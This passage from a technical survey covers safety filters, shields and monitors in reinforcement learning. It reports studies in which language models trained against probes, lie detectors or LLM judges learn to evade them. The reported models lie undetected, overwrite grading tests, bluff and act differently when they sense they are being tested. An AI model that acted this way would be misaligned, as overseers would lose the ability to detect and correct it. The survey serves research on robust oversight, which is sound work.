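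A designer can reduce the conflict by separating the reasons for intervening. The agent should learn from an override when a filter blocks an action because it is dangerous, but not when a technician stops the robot for maintenance. When the filter overrides an action, the program could record the proposed action and apply a penalty. When someone presses the stop button, it could record only the executed action, with no penalty. This is harder with takeovers like those in HACO, because the signal doesn't show whether the person was reacting to danger.

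### Detectors that the agent can't influence

The objection that intervention penalties may teach an agent to avoid the detector is much weaker if the detector responds only to real danger and the agent can't affect how it works. The agent then can't gain by hiding or by changing the detector's input, so it can reduce the penalty only if it stops proposing dangerous actions.

Simulated training can come close to this. A filter inside a simulator can read the exact position of every obstacle, so a robot can't hide from it behind a pallet. The filter's detector may still be too cautious or use an inaccurate model of the robot's motion, but the agent can't tamper with the information it receives. Results with language models are similar. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that a penalty based on exact checks of what a model had done improved both its compliance and its useful work. In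 *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a model trained with a penalty based on fallible monitors learned to evade them.

Both conditions are harder to meet on a real machine. A robot's camera moves with the robot, so the robot's actions partly determine what the detector can observe. A learned detector makes mistakes that an agent can discover through trial and error, as the Road Runner agent did when it got past the first blocker Saunders and colleagues trained. A human supervisor can be distracted or, like Adam, intimidated.

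A designer can check for evasion during training by measuring violations with a sensor that isn't used to calculate the penalty, such as a bump sensor or an overhead camera. If the robot is learning the constraint, attempted violations should fall along with overrides. If overrides become rare but the separate sensor shows the robot crossing the walkway as often as before, the robot has learned where the detector fails.

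## Language models trained against monitors

Developers of language models rarely have a detector as reliable as a robot's filter inside a simulator. It is usually impractical to check exactly whether an answer is honest or a program does what it should, so developers train another model to judge. The judge makes mistakes, and the text it judges comes from the model being trained.

### What takes the place of the shield

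A safety layer can check a language model at several points. A classifier can read the finished answer. A permission check can inspect each tool call, such as a request to book a flight, before a program carries it out. A monitor can read the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that a developer could block a flagged response, replace it with a safer action or review it in more depth. A small classifier called a probe can read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text.

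Some of these layers work much like those on robots. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks tool calls that break its rules and computes argument values that the rules would allow. One version changes the probabilities of the next token while the model writes the call, which amounts to action masking. OpenAI halts a process flagged by a security alert unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

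In most of the training experiments, however, the model finishes its answer without being blocked, and the detector's output then affects what the model learns from that answer. The trainer can subtract a penalty from the reward, leave flagged answers out of the training data, or use the detector to decide which of two answers the model should prefer. The trainer can also add a probe's score to the training objective separately from the reward.

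Training changes the activations that a probe reads, whereas a barrier function measures distance the same way however the robot's policy changes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a model during training on an ordinary coding reward. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. A fixed probe can therefore become less accurate even when evading it would not increase the model's reward.

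### How many lies a detector has to catch

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant about rumoured problems, and the assistant's notes record that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

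Cundy and Gleave's detector was a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on 5 percent of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie that the detector missed earned 2, and a lie that it caught earned −1. The scheme represents a company whose cheap raters prefer the lies and whose expensive raters check only the answers that the detector flags.

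If the detector catches a share d of the lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

This is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever d is above one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies would escape detection should therefore become honest even with a mediocre detector.

The results depended on the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an on-policy method, has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With GRPO, the model lied in over 85 percent of its answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, kept lies below 25 percent at realistic detection rates.

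GRPO also penalizes the model for diverging from a reference model. Its objective is R − βD, where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's answer probabilities are from the reference model's, and β is the weight of the penalty. The table gives some of Cundy and Gleave's results, with β at its default of 0.1 except where stated.

| Training | Lies the detector catches | Deceptive answers after training |
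|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO, β below 0.05 | about 68% | about 90% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Raising β brought deception down toward zero when the detection rate was about 68 percent, but made much less difference when it was about 91 percent. For comparison, the original Llama model lied in about 22 percent of its answers.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between the algorithms to exploration. GRPO samples many answers to the same question and gets feedback on which lies succeed, whereas DPO has only one pair of answers per question to learn from. But GRPO's scores come from a reward model, not directly from the detector. The reward model has to learn from labelled examples which lies the detector misses, and there are few such examples when the detector is good. When Cundy and Gleave used a reward model that predicted the labels more accurately, GRPO needed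 a better detector to produce an honest model. Some of the honesty in the main experiment therefore came from the reward model failing to learn that the labels favoured undetected lies. Larger models may learn this from fewer examples, although a comparison of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

In the main experiment, expensive raters corrected the detector's false alarms. Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper version that penalized every flagged answer without a human check. In these preliminary runs, most answers were honest when the detector caught 80 to 90 percent of lies, but deception rose again at higher detection rates, where false alarms became common. To catch more than 99 percent of lies, the detector had to flag over 10 percent of truthful answers. Penalizing a truthful answer also gives the model information about what the detector reacts to.

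### Accuracy before and during training

Developers usually evaluate a monitor on a fixed set of examples before using it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda found that these evaluations predict little about training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems with GRPO. The model could cheat by overwriting the tests that graded its programs. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

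The model still learned to cheat in most runs when training added a penalty from a probe or from a larger language model acting as a judge. To find out why, Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors that correctly identified which programs cheated, except in a random 10 or 30 percent of cases. These suppressed cheating as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because their mistakes had no pattern for the model to exploit.

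With the monitor that was right 90 percent of the time, cheating received an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. These averages come from a reward of 3.5 for a program that passes, 0.5 for one that only compiles, a penalty of 3 and a success rate of 35 percent. With the same rewards, penalty and success rate, cheating would score higher than honest work if the monitor's accuracy fell below about 82 percent. A low success rate makes the problem worse, since the honest model often receives little reward even when the monitor judges it correctly. Easier problems helped, since without a monitor the model learned to cheat in every run on the hardest set of problems but in only 60 percent of runs on the easiest.

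Wong and colleagues also compared four language models as judges. All four did about equally well on the fixed examples, but during training the more capable judges lost less accuracy and allowed less cheating. Letting a judge reason before giving a verdict helped one model and hurt another.

Small penalties didn't stop the cheating, and large ones increased the incentive to change the activations that the probe read. Under the heaviest penalty, which was proportional to the monitor's score, 40 percent of runs ended with a model that wrote only incorrect programs. Leaving flagged answers out of training instead of penalizing them prevented the shift in activations, but the model could still cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start. This method didn't help when the monitor was a judge.

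Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to a task in which the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. They used a more sensitive threshold, easier subjects and a stronger judge. The rate of invention was 86 percentage points lower than in unmonitored training. The original judge had made no difference. A redesigned probe lowered the rate by only 9 points.

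A low monitor score at the end of training isn't good evidence of success either. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming tasks with one visible test and several hidden ones. A program that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as cheating. Two of their monitors measured how early in its written reasoning the model settled on its final program, since a program that passes only the visible test needs little thought. They trained three models with each monitor, changing only the random seed.

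| Monitor | Cheating after training, three runs | Median monitor score |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment at five points in the reasoning | 16%, 88%, 94% | 0 in every run |
| Commitment at one early point | 9%, 13%, 93% | 0 in every run |

The scores do not distinguish the model that cheated on 9 percent of tasks from the one that cheated on 94 percent. A third monitor, a probe, also gave scores close to zero while the model cheated on at least 95 percent of tasks, but for a simpler reason. Zhou and Tao had validated the probe at the end of the program, but during training they read it after an added question and answer. Its score there was near zero from the beginning, so there was almost no penalty.

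All these runs penalized the model only weakly for drifting from its original version. Zhou and Tao took that setting from a 2026 study in which Taufeeque and colleagues varied both this drift penalty and a penalty based on a probe's output. By their account, cheating and evasion were common when the drift penalty was weak, and honest models appeared when both penalties were strong enough. This fits Cundy and Gleave's results with GRPO, but Zhou and Tao's runs show that a single setting can produce very different models.

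### Making the honest answer pay

An exact checker doesn't remove the problem if it can check only one of the possible answers. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a program was correct or buggy. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the program failed, and it earned a reward of r if the program did fail on that input. The answer "correct" earned b without any check, because tests can't prove that a program is correct. A model could therefore bluff by calling a buggy program "correct" and always earn b.

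Suppose the model finds a working input with probability p. Honest attempts then earn more than bluffing if

pr/b > 1.

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's code models had a success rate of 0.735, so the reward for the honest answer had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. They tested the rule in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended in general bluffing, although some moved toward it at first. This early shift came from programs that were correct, because rewarding the model for saying "correct" about them also made it more likely to say so about buggy ones.

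Slightly below the threshold, some models recovered because training made them better at proving their honest answers, which raised p. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation on the logic puzzles with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. Every model trained below the threshold with the lottery ended up bluffing, because getting better at proving its answers didn't increase its reward.

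Rewarding the honest answer much more caused the opposite error. At pr/b = 3, the two code models recognized only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct. A trainer can instead start with a large reward for the honest answer and lower it once the model's success rate has risen. On one set of logic puzzles, this kept the model at least 67 percent honest in three runs, at a reward ratio that had left it at most 47 percent honest when used from the start.

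In another set of puzzles, a model learned to bluff, but a probe fitted before training could still recover the right answer from its activations. The reward had changed what the model said without removing this information, so a probe that was not used in the reward could have revealed the bluffing.

### Probes that stayed accurate

Some models have improved when trained on a probe's reward, without learning to evade the probe. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to teach Gemma 3 12B to correct or withdraw false claims. The probes took their input from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text. The model in training could therefore change its words, but it could not evade the probes by changing its own internal representations.

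The complete system reduced false claims by 58 percent. Only 10 points of this came from the model making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 35 came from the rest of the text becoming more accurate when the model inserted corrections as it wrote, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it didn't improve by saying less. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the task was easier than evading the probe, but they think this could change with further training.

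Another approach, used in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), is to refit the probes after each change to the model. The model's behaviour improved, and a new probe could still detect the target property about as well as a probe on the original model.

The training algorithm may explain a similar result in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), which used DPO. Its probes remained highly accurate after training, scoring between 0.977 and 0.987 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the preferences came instead from a classifier that read only the text, separate probes fell to 0.866. So a monitor that reads activations isn't always more fragile than one that reads text. Wong and colleagues did not protect their probes with a frozen copy or regular refitting, and they trained their model with GRPO, which gave it many chances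 to find behavior that went unpunished.

### Forbidden tool calls

A permission check on tool calls is a language model's closest equivalent to a robot's shield, because it can stop an action before it happens. It is hard to find an experiment that penalizes a model for each blocked call and then tests it without the check.

The closest work is *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), which trains models with a reward that discourages them from using a risky tool before they have sufficiently tried the standard ones. This reward resembles a penalty for exceeding permissions, but it depends on the order of the tool calls, not on whether a safety layer blocked one. According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), strong penalties on tool use early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether, much as the car with too many false alarms learned to park.

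*AgentLTL* (2026) measured what models do when a check blocks a call and warns them. They dropped the call in the vast majority of cases. For rules about the order and number of calls, they repeated it less than 1.1 percent of the time. The warnings also made some models less efficient, adding about 6 calls for one and 10 for another. A model that obeys a warning may still make the same call without the check, so these results can't replace a test with the check removed.

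### Monitors kept out of the reward

Developers can monitor a model without using the monitor's verdicts in training. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping at least one monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the others. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is an obvious candidate. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that penalizing flagged reasoning can hide misbehaviour instead of ending it.

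In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. OpenAI has also reported that graders previously scored the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, by accident during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in an external review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

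Anthropic has had similar accidents. One technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

A monitor can lose accuracy even when it is kept out of the reward. Wong and colleagues took models that had learned to evade one judge and had three judges that weren't used in training evaluate their work. The original judge's accuracy had dropped by 43 percent, and the accuracy of the other three dropped by 30 to 34 percent. The judges were different models but shared weaknesses. A separate check is more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence, such as the hidden tests that Zhou and Tao used to catch the models whose monitor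 scores were zero.

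## Keeping, relaxing or removing the layer

If the safety layer will stay on permanently, the agent doesn't need to learn the constraint, and the designer can drop the intervention penalty. The agent trains on the task reward alone, and the layer replaces any unsafe action the agent proposes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that, with an ideal filter, a permanent layer doesn't make the agent worse at its task in the long run.

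### What a perfect filter costs

The theorem is about tasks in which any chance of failure is unacceptable. It uses the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the agent safe forever. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in that set. A perfect filter executes a safe action whatever the agent proposes, and never changes a proposal that is already safe.

Suppose the warehouse robot can move at 1, 2 or 3 metres per second, and only the highest speed would end in a crash. Moving at 1 is worth 5 points in the long run, and moving at 2 is worth 7. The filter replaces a proposal of 3 with 1, so the agent finds that its three proposals are worth 5, 7 and 5. The best proposal is worth 7, which is also the value of the best safe action. In general,

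max over all proposals a of [r(s, aₑ) + γV(s′)] = max over safe actions a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where aₑ is the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a, and V(s′) is the average value of the next state. The two sides are equal because the filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and the agent can get any safe action by proposing it.

The best return under the filter therefore equals the best return of any policy that never fails. An agent within ε of this return under the filter also matches the best never-failing policy to within ε, as long as it keeps the same filter after training. Algorithms that converge on ordinary tasks also converge here, because the filter is part of the agent's environment.

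The theorem's comparison is with the best policy that never fails, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall. A drone whose shield tolerates no risk would still have to fly the long way round the building. If a gust could push the drone any distance, however improbably, no state would be safe forever and a perfect filter couldn't exist. Optimality in the theorem also depends only on reward, so a policy whose actions the filter corrects at every step can still be optimal. A designer who wants to limit motor wear has to include it in the reward, or keep a small penalty for corrections, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did with their drone.

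### Experiments with permanent filters

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tested two filters on a simulated car that had to either reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall, or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action if the car could then stop safely. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe.

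In five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The neural-network filter allowed some, but there were fewer than with the constrained method CPO or with an unfiltered agent whose episodes ended at each violation. The filtered agents earned at least as much reward as those two. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter also learned faster and earned more than the rest, probably because it wasted less time driving into the wall.

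These results fit the theorem, but they don't measure the distance to the best safe policy, which is unknown for these tasks. The violation counts also leave out any violations during the 2 million simulated steps that trained the fallback policy, at least 13 times as many steps as either task policy received.

*FAITH*, which also trains its task policy without a safety term, applied the idea to a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. The robot had to follow walking commands while keeping its whole body out of a protected area. With FAITH, it succeeded in 99.95 percent of 4,096 runs, compared with 80.37 percent for a policy with no filter, and kept 97 percent of that policy's return. A conventional barrier filter could match this safety rate only with settings where its return was 8 to 11 percent lower than FAITH's. With a slightly looser setting, it matched FAITH's return and was safe in 99.71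 percent of runs, so FAITH's advantage on this task was small.

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to contests between two robots. If both have perfect filters and both stick to safe actions, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original one, so neither robot could do better by switching to another safe policy. In the experiments, two simulated four-legged robots played a touchdown game. In one version, each tried to cross the other's line first, and in the other, one attacked and one defended. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

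During training, the comparison methods handled safety by ending the episode at a violation, applying a fixed penalty, or using CPO or the Lagrangian method. Each also competed in the tournament with the filter added after training. The table gives win rates against all the competing methods.

| Training method | Symmetric game, no filter | Symmetric game, with filter | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, with filter |
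|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | not tested | 76.5% | not tested | 77.5% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training made every comparison method safer but changed its win rate by no more than 7.4 points. In the attack-and-defence game, the win rates of three of the four methods fell by between 10 and 22 points. These policies had never trained with a filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them.

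An ablation of *FAITH* on a simulated car supports the same conclusion. The return was 19.2 when the task policy learned through the filter and 9.0 when it did not. However, the filter-only policy that Yang and colleagues trained for CBF-RL did well only while the filter was on. A designer who intends to keep the layer should therefore train with it, but shouldn't expect the resulting policy to work without it.

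### Imperfect and expensive filters

Real filters make both kinds of mistake. The touchdown robot trained with a filter still broke a safety rule in 10 percent of symmetric games. In real trials against a human opponent, it broke one in two of ten attacks and one of ten defences. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover filters that make these mistakes, and *Turning Safety into Competence* leaves open how far small filter errors can push a policy from equilibrium.

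A filter can also be safe but too strict. If the warehouse robot's filter blocked 2 metres per second as well as 3, every proposal would lead to a speed of 1, and the best available value would fall from 7 to 5. Training could not recover the difference. Eisele and colleagues saw a similar effect in an ablation on the cart-and-pole task. When they removed one regularization term from their filter's training, the filter still worked well, but it restricted the system more and task performance fell.

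Sometimes no safe action exists, and a filter that can only choose among safe actions has nothing to offer. *FAITH* trains its filter, a neural network, to minimize

‖aₑ − a‖² + λ · max(0, Q_h(s, aₑ) + δ),

where Q_h is the predicted severity of the worst future violation, with positive values meaning that a violation will occur, and δ is a safety margin. If some action is safe, the filter picks one close to the proposal. If none is, a large λ makes it pick the action with the least predicted harm. When the simulated humanoid received a hard push, the filter often made it fall away from the protected area instead of trying to stay upright. This raised the share of safe runs from 21.5 percent without a filter to 85.5 percent, although the average return fell from 123 to 80.

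The same design also makes a filter faster to run, because the network computes the correction in one pass. A version that searched through 1,025 random actions whenever a proposal failed took 18 times as long and was less safe on the car task. A designer can also leave the layer on only in critical situations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) points out that a task may have only a few of these, and that the designer can compute a shield for those states and let the agent act freely elsewhere. This saves computing time without requiring a test of the whole policy with the layer removed, but the designer has to know in advance which situations are critical.

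### Loosening the threshold

Instead of keeping the layer unchanged or removing it, the designer can raise the level of risk that the detector tolerates. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two thresholds in a grid world with lava and slippery floors. The shield masked every move whose risk exceeded 1 percent in one condition and 0.1 percent in the other, which in effect set how far the agent had to stay from the lava. Agents trained with either shield earned a high reward early, with few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

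*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* proposes iterative weakening, which loosens the shield temporarily. If the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers its strictness setting from δ to δ − ε, which allows more actions, and restores δ as soon as the agent moves on. This needs no new computation because the shield already has a safety value for each action. It helps when the agent is stuck because the shield is wrongly blocking safe actions, but it also loosens the shield when the only way forward is dangerous.

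A shield that learns from data can become stricter or looser. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield as the agent gathers experience. The agent has to try a blocked action to find out whether it is harmless, so the method must explore beyond what the current shield allows. The paper describes a trade-off between safety and exploration.

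*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) recommends tightening the shield after training, rather than training under a strict layer and relaxing it later. Its final shield treats any action that the agent has not explored enough as if it led to a violation. Using this shield during training would make learning impossible, but the agent has less need to try unfamiliar actions afterwards. This approach makes sense if the designer is mainly concerned about what the agent has never encountered.

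### Fading out a shield

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested how best to switch a shield off. They used six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, a rover must cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel. In others, the agent must get through a maze of traps, avoid patrolling robots or escape from a faster robot. A program tracks every position the agent might be in, and the shield masks any action that could lead from any of them to disaster or a dead end. To compute the shield, the designer needs to know which events are possible but not how likely they are.

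The agents trained with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes. In two conditions, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. It then either switched off at once or faded out, applying at each step with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table shows the average number of violations over the six tasks, with at most one per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
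|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch, the agents broke the constraint in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. They had relied on the mask, so they had to learn from accidents which actions it had blocked. Fading the shield out prevented almost all of these violations.

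The agents received no intervention penalty, so they learned the constraint from accidents. If an agent chooses an unsafe action with probability u and the layer blocks it with probability p, an unsafe action gets through with probability (1 − p)u. At the start of the fade, u might be 0.2 and p 0.95, so 1 percent of the agent's actions are unsafe and get through. By the time p has fallen to 0.2, the agent may have reduced u to 0.01, which brings the share to 0.8 percent. Removing the layer all at once at the start would raise it to 20 percent.

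The method has a weakness when accidents are rare. In the task with the faster robot, the shield blocks some moves that would very rarely cause a collision. Carr and colleagues found that an unshielded agent seldom faces consequences for these moves, so it has little to learn from. Fading out the shield would leave the agent just as free to make them, and a collision may be severe even if it is rare.

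The abstract's claim that the agents remain safe after the initial shielded phase is stronger than the results support. If the last column also covers 5,000 episodes, five violations amount to a rate of 0.1 percent. Carr and colleagues suggest switching off a shield when it is too cautious and the outcome it prevents is unfortunate but not critical. After losing the shield, their agents still had the program that tracked their possible positions, which provided the information the shield had used.

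### Testing without the layer

A removal test can begin with the layer still on, by measuring the share of episodes in which it overrides the agent. Removing the layer can raise the failure rate by at most that share. If the share is high, there is no reason to test the agent without the layer.

In a record-only trial, the detector runs at every step but the machine carries out whatever the policy proposes, so the record also shows what happens after the layer would have stepped in. Suppose the detector would have intervened in 60 of 3,000 episodes, and 6 of those ended in failure. In the other 54, the override would probably have been a false alarm, although luck may have saved the agent in some. Failures with no recorded override are dangers that the detector misses. Because the layer doesn't prevent accidents during such a trial, the trial belongs in a simulator or somewhere with soft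 walls.

Trials with the layer completely off can reveal problems that don't appear while the layer is still recording. A policy may depend on something the layer computes, such as the distance to the nearest constraint, which is unavailable once the layer is off. Yang and colleagues ran such trials with humanoids but did not report how many.

The agent must also have no way to tell that it is being tested. In one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, the agents took a forbidden shortcut only when they could see that the supervisor was absent, so a test with the supervisor visibly present would have missed this. Language models may pick up subtler signs. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognized that they were being tested and took fewer covert actions when they did.

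### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a policy completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001, so the designer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

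A failure rate of 0.1 percent still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. To get the limit down to one failure in a million, the designer would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Two failures in n trials roughly double the limit, to about 6.3/n. *FAITH*'s walking humanoid had a safety rate of 99.95 percent, which corresponds to two failures in 4,096 runs and puts the limit at about 0.15 percent, or 1,500 failures in a million.

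The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials consist of 100 repeats in each of 30 warehouses, and the robot's success depends only on the layout, the designer effectively has 30 trials, and the limit is close to 10 percent. Choosing among policies also weakens the result. A policy that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5 percent chance of passing the test, so if a team tests 20 such policies, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes.

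The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* describes a cart-and-pole experiment in which the policy had to move the cart slowly to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. The policy trained on runs of 200 steps, and it stayed safe without a shield in all 100 test runs of that length. If the risk had been the same at every step, this record would have put an upper limit of about 14 percent on the failure rate in runs of 1,000 steps. But the policy's measured safety in those longer runs was essentially zero.

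The paper defines that measure as the share of visited states that are safe. A policy that stayed safe for its first 200 steps would then score at least 20 percent, so the figure more likely refers to whole runs. Under either reading, training on 200-step runs does not teach a policy to avoid a slow drift that breaks the limit at step 300, and 200-step trials cannot reveal that drift, however many are run. With its shield on, the same policy stayed safe in every run of both lengths.

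A test of removing the layer should vary whatever is likely to differ in use, including task length, layout, load, lighting and the behaviour of people nearby. Each new condition needs its own trials. A shield that checks every step against a correct model of the machine has an advantage over the learned policy here, because its protection doesn't depend on how long the policy's training episodes were.

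### Whether the lost actions come back

An agent that learns from an intervention penalty learns where the detector intervenes, which isn't the same as where the danger begins. The warehouse robot whose filter enforces v ≤ 0.5h needs 4.2 seconds to get from 2 metres to 25 centimetres from the wall. If it has learned the rule perfectly, it takes just as long without the filter. Wagener and colleagues' theorem for SAILR includes this effect in its bound on lost return, which grows with the probability that the layer would have overridden the best policy.

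The results are consistent with this, although none isolates false alarms. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' two most heavily penalized drone policies earned no more reward without the filter than with it. They also earned less than policies that had never trained with a filter, which gained reward partly by leaving the permitted area. When Carr and colleagues faded out their shields, the agents' reward stayed close to that of agents that kept them. In Könighofer and colleagues' final tests of the reckless snakes, every agent won fewer games without the shield than with it.

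In a simple, direct experiment, a researcher could make a detector raise false alarms in one harmless corridor, train an agent with a penalty, remove the layer and count how often the agent uses the corridor. None of the studies described so far did this.

Some of the lost freedom comes from the penalty rather than the filter, as with the robot that detours around a narrow aisle to avoid penalties for corrections. If the designer drops the penalty, keeps the filter and continues training, the robot has a reason to return to the aisle. It still can't take actions the filter blocks.

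To get those actions back, the designer has to change the detector and then train the agent further. If the filter's constant rises from 0.5 to 1, the robot is allowed to approach the wall twice as fast, and the same trip can take 2.1 seconds. But its policy still outputs the old speeds, and its value estimates still include the old penalties. The robot has to try the newly permitted speeds to learn that they are no longer penalized. Eisele and colleagues avoid leftover penalties by retraining the policy from scratch each time their filter changes.

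The risk depends on how the detector becomes less restrictive. Better sensors or a better model of the machine can let it allow more harmless actions without allowing more dangerous ones, while loosening the threshold on the same detector allows more of both. Suppose a detector blocks 1,000 proposed actions, of which 950 are harmless and 50 dangerous. With a looser threshold, it blocks 300, including 45 of the dangerous ones, so the agent can now take 695 more harmless actions and 5 dangerous ones. If those 5 earn more reward than the alternatives, further training will make the agent choose them more often.

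Removing the layer for further training would give the agent the most freedom, but the agent would have to discover the true limits through accidents and could forget what it had learned. When Saunders and colleagues stopped blocking their Atari agents after the human oversight phase, the agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty continued.

A gradual approach limits how much can go wrong at once. The designer loosens the threshold slightly, trains the agent with the penalty at the new threshold, and uses a separate sensor to check whether real violations have increased. But each round produces a new policy, so a clean record from the previous round no longer applies, and the designer has to run the 3,000 trials again.
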